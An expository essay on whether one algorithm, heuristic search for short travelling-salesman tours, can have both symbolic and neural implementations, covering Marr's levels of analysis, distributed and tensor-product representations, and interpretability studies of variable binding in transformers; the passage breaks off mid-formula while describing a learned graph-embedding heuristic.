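# Symbolic and distributed implementations of the same algorithm in machine learning

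## The travelling salesman argument and the levels of description it uses

AI researchers have built reasoning systems in two main ways. Symbolic systems store information as discrete tokens, such as words or logical formulas, and apply rules that a programmer has written. Neural networks store it in large arrays of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are correct. Researchers often treat these as rival accounts of how a machine could reason. In *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) argued that such disputes make little progress partly because the two sides describe the same systems at different levels. One of their examples is a program that plans a short round trip through a set of cities.

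### The problem and heuristic search

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list once and returns to the start, given the distance between each pair of cities. A computer could in principle list all such tours and keep the shortest, but the number of tours grows very quickly with the number of cities. With n cities and a fixed starting city, there are n − 1 choices for the next stop, n − 2 for the one after, and so on, which gives (n − 1)! orderings. If distances are the same in both directions, each tour has the same length as its reverse, so there are (n − 1)!/2 different tours to compare.

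Ten cities give 9!/2 = 181,440 tours, which a laptop can check in a moment. Thirty-three cities give about 1.3 × 10³⁵. *In pursuit of the traveling salesman* (Cook, 2017) estimates that checking those one by one would have taken the fastest supercomputer of 2009 trillions of years.

Better exact methods exist, but the best general guarantee that Cook reports is for a 1962 method whose running time grows in proportion to n²2ⁿ, which is still exponential. Nobody knows a method whose running time stays below some fixed power of n for every set of cities. Deciding whether a tour shorter than a given length exists is NP-complete, so a fast general method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose proposed answers a computer can check quickly. Particular instances can often be solved with enough work, and the record in Cook's account has 85,900 cities.

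A salesman who has to leave in the morning will settle for a short tour without proof that it is the shortest. He can find one with a heuristic, a rule that scores or picks the next option without guaranteeing the best result. The simplest heuristic for tours is the nearest-neighbour rule, which is to always drive to the closest city not yet on the route. Cook applies it to a 42-city map of the United States, starting in Phoenix. The route looks good across the south, but in the Pacific Northwest there are no new cities left nearby, and it has to cross the whole country to reach the ones it skipped. It is 1,013 units long, about 45% longer than the best tour, which is 699.

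Heuristic search is a procedure that uses a heuristic to build or improve candidate solutions step by step. For tours it can be a short loop:

- start with one city;
- compute a score for every city not yet on the route;
- append the city with the best score;
- repeat until no city is left, then return to the start.

The scoring rule is separate from the loop and can be written as a function h(route so far, candidate city). For the nearest-neighbour rule, h is minus the distance from the last city on the route to the candidate. Hamrick and Mohamed's argument depends on the fact that a programmer can replace h without changing the loop.

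### Neural networks and their training

One thing a programmer can put in the place of h is a neural network. The basic design, as Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, describe it, has stayed the same since the field began. A network consists of simple units with weighted links between them. Each unit takes on a number, its activation, which depends on the weighted sum of the activations of the units that feed into it. In a common form,

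aⱼ = f(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ + bⱼ),

where wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link from unit i to unit j, bⱼ is a constant, and f is a fixed function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Most networks arrange their units in layers, each of which feeds the next. The list of numbers that the units of one layer take on for a given input is that layer's activation vector. To score a city, the program encodes the route so far and the candidate as numbers, passes them to the first layer, and reads the score off the last.

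People write the learning algorithm and lay out the layers, but training sets the weights. Large networks have billions or trillions of them. The learning algorithm, usually backpropagation, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error in the network's output, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions, the outputs improve.

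There are therefore two procedures, which are easily confused. The learning procedure changes the weights until training ends. The trained network then uses those fixed weights to turn inputs into outputs. Someone who had read all the training code would know the learning procedure completely but might still not know what steps the trained network takes to get from a map to a score.

### Marr's three levels

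Hamrick and Mohamed apply a framework from David Marr, who studied vision in brains and machines. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) argued that fully understanding an information-processing device requires describing it at three levels, which he explained using the example of a supermarket cash register.

A description at the computational level specifies the problem a system solves as a relation between inputs and outputs, which for the cash register is addition. Marr also explained why addition is the right operation by appealing to what shoppers expect of a bill. These expectations together define addition: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't affect the total, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price.

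The algorithmic level describes the steps the system uses to solve the problem and the representations those steps operate on. A cash register typically uses Arabic numerals, adds the rightmost digits first, and carries when a sum exceeds nine. The implementation level describes how a physical system carries out those steps. A child with a pencil and a machine with transistors may follow the same carrying procedure through quite different physical processes.

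Marr called the levels coupled, "but only loosely", and each leaves a wide choice at the level below. Hamrick and Mohamed adopt his scheme but shift the emphasis of the lowest level from the physical device to realisation "either physically or in software". A programming language or a neural network can therefore count as implementation, even though neither is hardware.

### The argument

The travelling salesman is the third of four case studies in the paper. The passage is only two paragraphs long, and its reasoning comes apart into five steps:

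1. A program can solve the travelling salesman problem approximately by heuristic search.
2. Heuristic search is an account at the algorithmic level, while the way a programmer realises the heuristic belongs to the implementation level.
3. A programmer can realise the heuristic in a symbolic programming language or with deep learning components, that is, with neural networks of many layers.
4. So one algorithmic account has both symbolic and neural realisations.
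5. So "symbolic reasoning or deep learning?" is often the wrong question to ask.

Hamrick and Mohamed conclude, with a "perhaps", that debates between the two camps have the wrong focus "because *both* symbolic reasoning and deep learning already coexist in many architectures". They would rather ask whether the algorithm suits the goal, whether the goal is the one people care about, and whether the architecture is good for learning or implementing the algorithm.

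Step 1 is beyond dispute. Step 3 rests on systems that existed when the argument was written. For example, in *Learning Combinatorial Optimization Algorithms over Graphs*, Dai, Khalil and colleagues (2017) used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to produce scoring rules for several hard graph problems, and reported that these performed very well compared with hand-designed rules.

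The drawback of replacing the nearest-neighbour rule with a learned heuristic is that the learned one is harder to reason about. The nearest-neighbour rule can be stated in a sentence, so mathematicians can prove things about it. Cook, for example, reports that if a direct trip is never longer than a detour, a fifty-city nearest-neighbour tour is at most four times as long as the best one. *Learning fine-grained search space pruning and heuristics for combinatorial optimization* (2020) points out that a learned heuristic is implicit in the trained model. People therefore cannot easily read it, and its many parameters make it hard to analyse mathematically.

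Step 4 holds if the description of the algorithm stops at "score the candidates and append the best", which fits both the written rule and the learned rule. The two programs may still choose different cities and return different tours, and a description detailed enough to predict the tour would then distinguish them. How much detail an algorithm's description should include is a separate question.

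Step 5 supports a fairly modest conclusion. A route planner that runs its search loop in ordinary code and gets its scores from a network has a symbolic part and a neural part, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two it "really" is. But someone who doubts that neural networks reason could accept every step and reply that the loop does the reasoning while the network supplies good guesses. The example doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't examine how the network itself works.

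### Where representation belongs

Step 2 is the weak point because Marr's own scheme places representation at the algorithmic level, alongside the algorithm's steps. He put it there because "the choice of algorithm often depends rather critically on the particular representation". In his example, the number thirty-seven is written 37 in Arabic numerals and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Roman numerals have no units or tens columns, so the usual carrying procedure cannot run on them, and changing the numerals means changing the steps too.

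The same seems to hold for heuristics. The nearest-neighbour rule looks up distances in a table and compares them, while a network multiplies activation vectors by weights. These use different representations, so by Marr's standard, replacing one with the other may change the algorithm, whatever else stays the same. Hamrick and Mohamed define the middle level as the level of "representations and algorithms". Yet when they discuss DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games, they treat its network's distributed representations (codes that spread each item over many units) as a matter of implementation.

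They also note that the levels apply to the parts of a system as well as to the whole, which offers a way to repair the argument. The visual network inside DQN is part of the game-playing agent's implementation, but it also has a goal, an algorithm and an implementation of its own. The route planner can be treated the same way. In the search loop, the heuristic is a component that returns a score, and how it computes that score is a matter of implementation. Taken as a system by itself, the heuristic has its own algorithmic level, and there the table of distances and the activation vectors may well require different algorithms, so step 2 is doubtful for the heuristic even though it is true of the search.

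Another repair is to add a level. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, used four levels, including one "at which an algorithm is committed to particular mechanisms". Hamrick and Mohamed say they considered splitting the algorithmic level in two, following a similar early scheme. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) argues for a level of computational architecture, meaning processors, memory and their organisation, between the algorithm and the physical substrate. On that account, "implementation" covers both an architecture implementing an algorithm and a physical substrate implementing an architecture.

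The distinction fits the route planner well. The written heuristic and the trained network can run on the same hardware but differ in architecture. One architecture may also implement another. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* attributes this point to the cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who held that a neural network could implement the kind of architecture that symbolic thought requires.

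Nesting the levels changes the argument less than the other repair does, and steps 4 and 5 still hold under it. It also shows how little those steps cover, since they concern only the program around the network and don't explain how the network arrives at its scores.

### The step that the argument does not take

A reader may easily slide from the conclusion about route planners to a stronger claim, which needs a number of its own:

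6. A symbolic algorithm may explain what a trained network itself does, even though the network's computation is distributed over many units.

Hamrick and Mohamed do not claim this in their discussion of the travelling salesman, and it does not follow from steps 1 to 5. In those steps, a designer chose heuristic search and wrote it down, so anyone who doubts that the planner searches can find the loop in the source code. Nobody wrote down an algorithm for the trained network in step 6. If it follows one, training produced it, and someone has to discover it.

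Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, note that a language model is easier to describe at the computational level than at the level of algorithms and representations. The model learns to predict the next word or word fragment of a text, and people wrote this training objective, so they know exactly what it rewards. Training determines the algorithms and representations, which need not sit in any particular place in the network.

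One result they report shows how misleading it can be to judge a model only by its answers. Researchers asked GPT-4, a language model from 2023, how many letters a list contained. It was correct 97% of the time when the right answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29. Anyone who tested it only on lists of 30 letters would have concluded that it was counting, but adding one for each letter should not work so much worse for 29. Ku and colleagues suggest that the model did better with 30 because that number is more common in written text.

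Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, make a related criticism of Hamrick and Mohamed's case studies. They observe that the DQN example lists Q-learning, a method for improving the network's estimates of future reward, at the algorithmic level. Q-learning is a learning procedure, so it doesn't specify what the trained network represents or what steps it takes to pick a move. Davies and Khakzar conclude that only "trivial applications" of Marr's levels to a trained network are possible until someone has interpreted it. One can say that its representations are its activation vectors and that its algorithm is the calculation from the first layer to the last, but this is true of every network and so doesn't explain how this particular one works.

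The criticism fits DQN better than it fits the travelling salesman case. Heuristic search runs each time the program plans a route and is not a learning procedure, so calling it the program's algorithm is informative. But it is the algorithm of only the part that a person wrote, and Davies and Khakzar's point still applies to the network that supplies the scores. A planner with a learned heuristic therefore involves three algorithms. People wrote the search loop and the learning procedure, and step 6 discusses the third, which the network uses to compute its scores.

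A symbolic explanation can apply at different levels, and Griffiths and colleagues warn that using a symbolic formalism does not settle which level is meant. Logic can describe the problem that a reasoner solves, or it can be a hypothesis about the steps the reasoner goes through, which is the kind of claim step 6 makes. If a network always picked the city that the nearest-neighbour rule would pick, the rule would correctly describe the function the network computes, but the network might still contain nothing that corresponds to a distance or to a comparison of two distances.

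He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference between the levels with a language model that completes sentences grammatically. Saying that the model can do this is a claim at the computational level. An algorithmic claim would be that it first finds the subject, then works out whether the subject is singular or plural, and then chooses the verb to match. An implementation claim would be that a particular set of units encodes the subject's number. Evidence for one claim need not support the others.

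Griffiths and colleagues doubt that behaviour alone can establish claims about algorithms. Neural networks now produce much of the behaviour that researchers once took as a sign of symbolic processing, so support for symbolic algorithms has to come from new kinds of evidence or from a better understanding of how the networks work internally. Griffiths and colleagues leave open whether networks implement traditional symbolic systems or work so differently that symbols play no part in explaining them, and they expect the truth to lie somewhere between. They think experiments alone will not settle the question, because researchers lack an agreed account of when one kind of system implements another.

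## What makes a representation symbolic or distributed

Whether a trained network can follow a symbolic algorithm depends partly on what "symbolic" means. The term describes how a system treats the items it works on, while "distributed" describes how those items map onto units or memory cells, so a single code can be both. People often write as if a code had to be one or the other. For example, *Neural Representation and Neural Computation* (Churchland and Sejnowski, 1990) held that representation in the brain appears very different from the symbolic expressions used in logic-based models of thought. That may well be true of brains, but it doesn't follow from the definitions.

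### Tokens, units and superposition

A symbolic representation is made of discrete tokens that stay the same when a system moves and combines them. The system processes these tokens using rules that refer to their form. In the route planner's list of cities, for example, "Dallas" is the same token in second place as in fifth, and the planner can apply a rule such as "swap the first two entries" without any information about Dallas.

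The best-known version of this idea is the "physical symbol system", which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1976. Its tokens are physical patterns that combine into larger expressions, and its processes make new expressions from old ones. Newell and Simon also hypothesized that a system of grounded symbols is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence, as Pineda explains in *The Mode of Computing* (2019), but one can adopt their definition without this hypothesis. Pineda models symbol processing with the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a digital computer. It rewrites strings of marks by fixed rules, and the marks have meaning only for the people who interpret them.

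Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart defined distributed representation in 1986 by how memory units relate to concepts. According to Pineda's summary of their view, this relation is one-to-one in a Turing machine and many-to-many in a distributed system. A local code has one unit for each item, while a distributed code represents each item as a pattern over many units and uses each unit in many items. A distributed code tolerates damage because losing one unit does not erase an item, and it can extend to new items that resemble familiar ones.

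Researchers have used "distributed" more loosely. The philosopher Tim van Gelder distinguished several senses in 1991, which LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* reviews. In the weakest sense, a representation is distributed if it extends over many units, but so does a picture, and some symbolic theories of the mind include mental pictures. Another sense is the coarse code, in which each unit responds to a wide range of things and the ranges overlap. Units for "west", "south" and "coast" can together identify San Diego, although none can alone. Overlapping circles in a Venn diagram work the same way, and symbolic models of logical reasoning have used them too.

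Van Gelder preferred a stricter criterion, superposition. Two items are superposed if the same resources represent both. He recognised that this comes in degrees, because items may share only some units, and a set of units can hold only so many items. A Hopfield network stores many patterns in one set of weights. According to LibreTexts, a network with N units can hold on the order of 0.18N distinct memories, or about 18 for a hundred units.

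Units within one network can also differ in how local they are. In 2005 Medler, Dawson and Kingstone trained a network on a logic problem and then disabled its 16 hidden units, those between input and output, one at a time. According to LibreTexts, disabling units with more local functions caused more severe and more specific errors. A neural network can thus contain fairly local codes. Symbolic models such as semantic networks, meanwhile, often build concepts from shared features. This is a form of superposition, so even the strict criterion does not separate symbolic models from neural networks.

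### Four codes that test the definitions

A programmer can tell a network which of 33 cities comes next with a one-hot vector, a list of 33 numbers with a 1 in that city's place and 0 everywhere else. Although it is a vector, it is a local code rather than a distributed one, because one unit stands for one city. Any two of these vectors are equally far apart, so the code makes Dallas no more similar to Houston than to Seattle. The vector also works as a symbol only if the network uses it in a rule that applies to cities as such.

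Characters on a computer are an example of the opposite case, symbols with a distributed representation. In the ASCII standard, A is the seven bits 1000001, B is 1000010 and Q is 1010001. Each letter is a pattern over seven bits and each bit takes part in many letters, so the code meets the 1986 definition of a distributed representation. Yet typed letters are very clear examples of symbols. A text editor's rules refer to whole characters, and overlaps between the patterns mostly mean nothing. A differs from Q in one bit and from B in two, but A is no closer to Q in any useful sense. One bit is an exception, because it alone distinguishes each capital from its small letter. There is also little superposition, because representing two letters at once takes two sets of seven bits, so different letters use the same bits only at different times.

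The nearest-neighbour rule works from a table of distances between cities. Each cell holds the distance between one pair, so the table is a local code for pairs. It is also a distributed code for individual cities, because a whole row of numbers represents Phoenix, and the cell for Phoenix and Dallas is part of the patterns for both. Nearby cities have similar rows, just as similar items often have similar patterns in a network. The written rule looks up one cell at a time by the names of the cities, but a programmer could feed the same rows to a network as vectors. The written heuristic is therefore symbolic more because of its processing than its data.

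Language models split text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and store an embedding vector for each one, a list of numbers adjusted during training. This vector is a distributed code. But the model has a fixed vocabulary with one vector per token, and it finds each vector by the token's number. This lookup is equivalent to multiplying a one-hot vector, which is a local code for the token, by a table of weights. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) lists these discrete embeddings among the features of language models that might favour symbolic computation. In later layers, the model mixes in information from the surrounding text, so "bank" has a different vector beside "river" than beside "loan", and the vectors no longer come from a fixed list.

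Pineda concludes that neural networks only simulate distributed codes, because people run them as ordinary programs on digital computers, where each activation has its own place in memory. He is right about the memory, but by the same reasoning a computer would contain no letters, only bits. A code can be local at one level of description and distributed at another, so anyone using either word needs to specify which items and units they mean. For questions about a network's algorithm, the relevant units are its activations.

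### Directions in activation space

An item inside a network can also correspond to a direction instead of a unit. Let a be the activation vector of a layer with n units, and let u be a fixed vector of length 1 with n entries. The dot product

a · u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

measures how far a extends along u. Adding c times u to the activation raises this measurement by c and leaves the measurement along any perpendicular direction as it was. A later layer can read the quantity off with one weighted sum. If u is one-hot, the direction is simply a unit, and the code is local.

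Rotating the axes can turn a distributed code into a local one, with a single unit for each item, if the items' directions are mutually perpendicular. But a layer with n units has room for only n such directions. If the network represents more items than that, some directions must overlap, and no choice of axes gives every item its own. The original axes also differ from rotated ones because the function f in each unit acts on the original axes.

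### A tour stored as a tensor product

A list of cities has an order. Adding the vectors for two cities loses that order, since A + B equals B + A. In 1990 Paul Smolensky, who regarded symbolic accounts of networks as approximations, published the tensor product representation, which preserves it. This method gives each position or other role a vector, multiplies it by the vector of whatever fills the role, and adds up the products.

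Take two cities and two tour positions:

- A = (0.6, 0.8) and B = (0.8, −0.6) are the fillers;
- r₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and r₂ = (1, −1)/√2 are the roles "first stop" and "second stop".

All four vectors have length 1, and the two roles are perpendicular. Writing a filler as a column and a role as a row (the small ᵀ marks the change from column to row), their product is a grid with every entry of the filler times every entry of the role. The tour "A, then B" is

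T = A r₁ᵀ + B r₂ᵀ

```
A r₁ᵀ = 1/√2 × [ 0.6   0.6 ]      B r₂ᵀ = 1/√2 × [  0.8  -0.8 ]
               [ 0.8   0.8 ]                     [ -0.6   0.6 ]

T     = 1/√2 × [ 1.4  -0.2 ]   ≈   [ 0.99  -0.14 ]
               [ 0.2   1.4 ]       [ 0.14   0.99 ]
```

No entry of T stands for a city. The 0.99 at the top left, for instance, is about 0.42 from A plus 0.57 from B, and both cities contribute to the other three entries as well. Even so, multiplying T by a role recovers the city that fills it:

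T r₁ = ½ × (1.4 − 0.2, 0.2 + 1.4) = (0.6, 0.8) = A

T r₂ = ½ × (1.4 + 0.2, 0.2 − 1.4) = (0.8, −0.6) = B

It works because T r₁ equals A(r₁ · r₁) + B(r₂ · r₁). The first dot product is 1 and the second is 0, so T r₁ equals A.

Rules can work on this code too. To exchange the first two stops, one reverses the signs in the second column of T, which leaves r₁ as (1, 1)/√2 in form but now attached to B. The result is exactly the grid for "B, then A":

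```
1/√2 × [ 1.4   0.2 ]
       [ 0.2  -1.4 ]
```

The same sign change would swap any other two cities, because it depends only on the roles. T is thus distributed over its four entries and also behaves as a symbolic structure, because its parts keep their identity in either position and a rule moves them whatever they are.

An ordinary list is a special case. If r₁ = (1, 0) and r₂ = (0, 1), the columns of T are A and B. If the fillers are also one-hot, T is a grid of zeros and ones with one unit for each pairing of a city with a position. The Hopfield and Tank network uses this code for tours.

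Recovery becomes harder when the roles are not perpendicular. Suppose r₂ were (1, 0) while r₁ stayed the same. Their dot product would be about 0.71, so T r₁ would include part of the second city and return A + 0.71B, or roughly (1.17, 0.38), instead of (0.6, 0.8). A different reading vector, u₁ = (0, √2), avoids this. Its dot product is 1 with r₁ and 0 with r₂, so T u₁ is exactly A. But u₁ is longer than r₁, so it can magnify small errors in T, and the reading vector has to grow longer as the roles become more alike.

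Even this remedy fails when there are three positions but only two dimensions. A vector that reads one role without leakage must be perpendicular to the other two, and if those two point in different directions, only the zero vector is perpendicular to both. Exact recovery of any 33-city tour therefore needs role vectors with at least 33 entries. If each city's vector has 100 entries, the grid has at least 3,300. A network with shorter role vectors will have some leakage, which it can handle by, for example, rounding the result to the nearest known city vector.

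Pineda reports that in 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn thought neural networks were limited in their ability to express syntactic structure. Smolensky's method answers part of this objection by showing that activations can carry such structure. However, a person chose the vectors in this construction, and training might produce something quite different.

### Roles and values in trained networks

McCoy and colleagues ran an early test on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a single vector at each step. In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018), they approximated the vectors of trained recurrent networks using a second network that could only produce tensor products of roles and fillers. On synthetic data, the approximation succeeded for networks that had learned to encode a sequence and reproduce it. They caution that the usual tasks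 for training sentence representations may not be enough to produce robust structure.

More recent studies concern transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each position in the text, and each layer adds its output to that vector. Components called attention heads move information between positions.

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer with 37.8 million weights on small programs. Each program had 16 lines of assignments, such as b = 8, q = b and z = q, and a last line naming the variable whose value the model had to give. To find that value, the model had to follow a chain of up to four assignments and ignore assignments outside the chain. They used 450,000 of the 500,000 programs in the data set for training.

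The model went through three phases. At first it had learned only to answer with a digit, and it scored about 12%. It then reached 56%, largely by answering with the number on the first line, a shortcut that often worked because long chains tended to start near the top. Much later, its accuracy rose above 99.9% on programs that were not in its training data.

Wu and colleagues changed the digit at the start of a chain of assignments, then copied activations from the model's run on the changed program into its run on the original. If copying at a given place altered the answer, that place carried the value. In most programs, these places followed the chain through successive layers. One attention head took part in two steps of the chain, which suggests that the model represents values in a similar way at each step.

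They then looked for separate directions for variable names and numbers. Out of 256 directions that summarised the residual stream, one classifier selected the 10 that best predicted the number on a line, and another selected 26 for the variable name. Swapping only the number directions between programs succeeded in 92.17% of cases, and swapping only the name directions succeeded in 87.08%. The name and the number lie in different directions of the same line's vector, so they seem to be bound by their shared position in the text, which is a simpler scheme than a full tensor product.

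The model still used its earlier shortcut, though. When the answer was on the first line, it mostly took the number straight from there, and Wu and colleagues left such programs out when they searched for the directions. "It follows the chain" therefore describes the model well on some inputs but poorly on others that it answers just as accurately.

A model trained for one puzzle might also be a special case. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) examined Llama3-70B, a general language model. They gave it two examples of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, and asked it to complete a third. Each example used different, randomly chosen tokens, so the model could not rely on familiar associations between words. It completed the third example correctly 95% of the time.

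Yang and colleagues proposed that the model does this in three stages. Early "symbol abstraction heads" turn each token into a variable, A or B, based on which other token it matches. "Symbolic induction heads" in the middle layers predict the next variable, and late "retrieval heads" look up the token the variable stands for in the unfinished example.

The main test separated a token from its role. In "sun dog sun" the last word has role A, and in "dog sun sun" the same word has role B. If a head's output carries only the word, copying it from one context to the other should make no difference, but if it carries the role, the model should switch to the other pattern. Yang and colleagues measured the switch as

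s = [f(c*, y*) − f(c*, y)] − [f(c, y*) − f(c, y)],

where f(c, y) is the model's score for answer y in context c, c* is the context with the copied activation, y is the original answer, and y* is the answer that the copied role calls for. A large s means that copying shifted the model's preference towards y*.

The effect of roles appeared first in early layers, at the end of each example, and then in middle layers, at the point where the model must answer. A similar test for literal tokens showed an effect in still later layers. A fairly small share of the heads accounted for these effects. The outputs of the abstraction heads were similar when the role was the same, even if the words differed, while those of the retrieval heads grouped by word. Based on these tests and others in which they disabled heads, Yang and colleagues call the three stages necessary and sufficient for the task.

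*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, interprets the result as learned variable binding that helps reconcile symbolic and neural accounts of reasoning. Two patterns and two variables are limited evidence for such a broad claim, but the result does count against the idea that a network needs built-in symbolic machinery to use variables.

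Li and Webb asked what makes such mechanisms appear. They trained small transformers from scratch on the same kind of pattern, then tested whether moving the activations along a direction would change the role from A to B. For each layer, they averaged the activations at the last token of the ABA examples to get a vector e_A, and did the same with ABB examples to get e_B. They then subtracted e_A and added e_B at that position. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the model then gave the answer of the opposite rule.

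With 200 training examples the flip rate was near 0%, and with 100,000 or more it was 100%. Models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens flipped 5% of the time, while those with 500 or more nearly always flipped. Training the 100-token models on ten rules instead of two raised their rate to 95%.

Li and Webb varied how many tokens appeared only in role A or only in role B. A model could learn which role each of these tokens had and ignore the pattern. All the models answered ordinary test questions almost perfectly, but the flip rate fell from 98% when no tokens had a fixed role to near 0% when all of them did. A low flip rate is less conclusive than a high one, because the test adds the same vector for every token and could miss a network that represents roles differently for different tokens.

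The small transformers also applied the rule differently from Llama3-70B. They had symbol abstraction heads, but used a rotation in place of induction and retrieval heads. The rotation moved the right token into the directions that determine the output. Li and Webb found the same signs of symbolic processing in altered transformers, and even in plain layered networks without attention. They conclude that varied data matters more than the network's design.

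### Discrete, hand-written and readable

A discrete code can lack rules for taking representations apart and recombining them, though people sometimes say "symbolic" when they mean only that a code is discrete. Pineda describes computing a function by looking up its values in a table. A table that listed a finished tour for every possible map would be entirely discrete, but it would have no rules for taking tours apart and recombining them. The grid T has continuous entries but supports such a rule. The cities recovered from it are discrete, and its entries can drift a little without changing which city is nearest.

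"Hand-written" is also a poor substitute for "symbolic". Nobody wrote the binding mechanism that Wu and colleagues found, and a person could set a network's weights by hand without giving it any symbols.

The confusion with "readable" is harder to avoid, because programmers usually name their symbols with ordinary words. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) mocked this habit, including in programs that stored the idea "happiness is a state of mind" as a link from a token HAPPINESS to a token STATE-OF-MIND. According to Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You*, he advised programmers to rename STATE-OF-MIND to something like G1073 and see whether they still admired the system. Renaming the token doesn't change how the program runs, but it removes much of the apparent understanding. *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes a similar warning from McDermott that a programmer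 who calls a main loop "UNDERSTAND" should instead call it "G0034" and then try to convince someone that it implements part of understanding.

The nearest-neighbour rule does fairly well on this test. If a programmer renames every variable, a patient reader can still see that the program takes a list, looks up numbers by pairs of entries, and keeps choosing the entry with the smallest number. The reader can't tell from the code that the entries are cities, because the same program could order factory jobs by the time it takes to switch from one to the next.

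John Wentworth argues more broadly in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that labels make a symbolic model look easier to understand than it is. His example is a diagram in which the season affects both rain and a sprinkler, each of which can make a pavement wet and therefore slippery. The mathematics doesn't use the labels, and with random strings in their place it would describe any system with the same structure. For Wentworth, interpreting a model means connecting its internal parts to things in the world. On this view, finding out whether an unlabelled node tracks rain is the same problem as finding out whether a unit in a neural network does.

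A later reviewer of the post agrees with the point but finds the title too strong, because the number of parameters also affects how easy a model is to interpret. A probabilistic model with 5 unlabelled parameters is easier to interpret than a network that needs 5,000 to solve the same problem, but if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, nobody can interpret either in practice.

Other readers replied that labels are sometimes connected to what they name. An engineer can connect "season" to a calendar and "sprinkler" to a sensor on the valve, and the connection is then part of the system. They also pointed out that a probabilistic model already has separate variables and a known procedure for drawing inferences from them. Someone who discovered that a neural network was running that procedure over a large set of unlabelled variables would have learned a great deal about the network,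 even before finding out what any variable meant. This reply seems right, and it limits Wentworth's claim to what the parts refer to. A written program usually makes it easier to tell which parts there are and how they interact.

McDermott's test also applies to the names that researchers give to parts of networks. "Symbol abstraction head" is at least as suggestive as "UNDERSTAND". If Yang and colleagues had called those heads G0034, readers would still know that copying the heads' output changes the pattern the model completes, and that the output depends much more on a token's role than on the token itself. Those findings support a claim about variables in this task, but they do not justify assuming that the same heads handle abstraction wherever the model appears to reason.

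## Heuristic search for a short tour, with a written rule and with a learned one

The tour-building loop is short enough to read in full, so nobody has to trust the names of its parts. With h as the scoring rule, it looks like this in pseudocode:

```
tour = [start]
unvisited = all cities except start
while unvisited is not empty:
    for each city c in unvisited:
        score[c] = h(tour, c)
    next = the unvisited city with the highest score
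    append next to tour
    remove next from unvisited
return tour, followed by start
```

The program calls h in a single line. The other lines store the tour so far, limit the choice to cities not yet on it, and close the tour at the end.

### Four cities on a line

Suppose four cities lie along a straight road, at positions 0 (the start), 1, −1.5 and 4. A salesman following the nearest-neighbour rule goes first to 1. From there −1.5 is 2.5 away and 4 is 3 away, so he turns back to −1.5. He then drives 5.5 to reach 4 and another 4 to get home. The tour is 0, 1, −1.5, 4, 0, and its length is 1 + 2.5 + 5.5 + 4 = 13.

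Any round trip has to cover the road between the two outermost cities in both directions, so the shortest possible length is 2 × 5.5 = 11. One rule that achieves this scores each city as minus its distance, with 1 more subtracted if the salesman has to turn round to reach it. When he is at 1, the city at −1.5 scores −3.5 and the city at 4 scores −3, so he goes on to 4 and visits −1.5 afterwards, for a length of 1 + 3 + 5.5 + 1.5 = 11. Both rules are symbolic and run in the same loop, but they produce different tours.

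The list of unvisited cities matters as much as either rule. The closest city to 1 is 0, so a salesman who used the nearest-neighbour rule without the list would drive back and forth between 0 and 1 forever. Neural solvers rely on the same device, called a mask, which excludes visited cities, typically by setting their scores to minus infinity.

A neural network can compute the nearest-neighbour score too, and on this road it needs only two hidden units. Let p be the position of the last city on the tour and c the position of the candidate. The units take on the activations

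a₁ = max(0, c − p) and a₂ = max(0, p − c),

and the output is h = −a₁ − a₂. At least one of the two activations is always zero and their sum is the distance, so h is minus the distance. This network gives every city the same score as the written rule and therefore produces the same tours.

A training step might change the output weight of a₁ slightly, from −1 to −0.8. At city 1, candidate 4 then scores −2.4 and candidate −1.5 still scores −2.5, so the loop picks 4 and the tour has length 11. The change only makes trips to the right count for less, but a test on this map alone would not distinguish the network from the rule about turning round. On the mirror image of the map, with cities at −1, 1.5 and −4, the network's tour has length 13, while the rule still gives 11.

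### A learned value for each city

A real map has more than one dimension, and the best next city can depend on the whole layout. *Learning Combinatorial Optimization Algorithms over Graphs* (Dai et al.) trains a network to compute the score from such a map. The network first computes a vector for each city, then uses these vectors to score the candidates.

The first stage is a graph embedding. Every city v has a vector μ_v, which has 64 entries in the travelling salesman experiments and starts out as all zeros. The network then updates all the vectors at once, using the formula

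μ_v ← relu( θ₁x_v + θ₂ Σ_u μ_u + θ₃ Σ_u relu(θ₄ w(v,u)) ).

Here relu replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the weights θ₁ to θ₄. The tag x_v is 1 if v is already on the tour and 0 otherwise. The sums run over the neighbours u of v, and w(v,u) is the distance between v and u. For tours, Dai and colleagues used the ten nearest cities as neighbours and included the coordinates of v in its tag.

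In the first round, the neighbours' vectors are still zero, so μ_v depends only on the city's own tag and the distances to its neighbours. In the second round, it also depends on the neighbours' vectors, which by then reflect their own tags and distances. After four rounds, the number used for tours, each vector carries information from up to four links away.

The second stage is the value function:

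Q(tour, v) = θ₅ᵀ relu( [ θ₆ Σ_u μ_u , θ₇ μ_v ] ).

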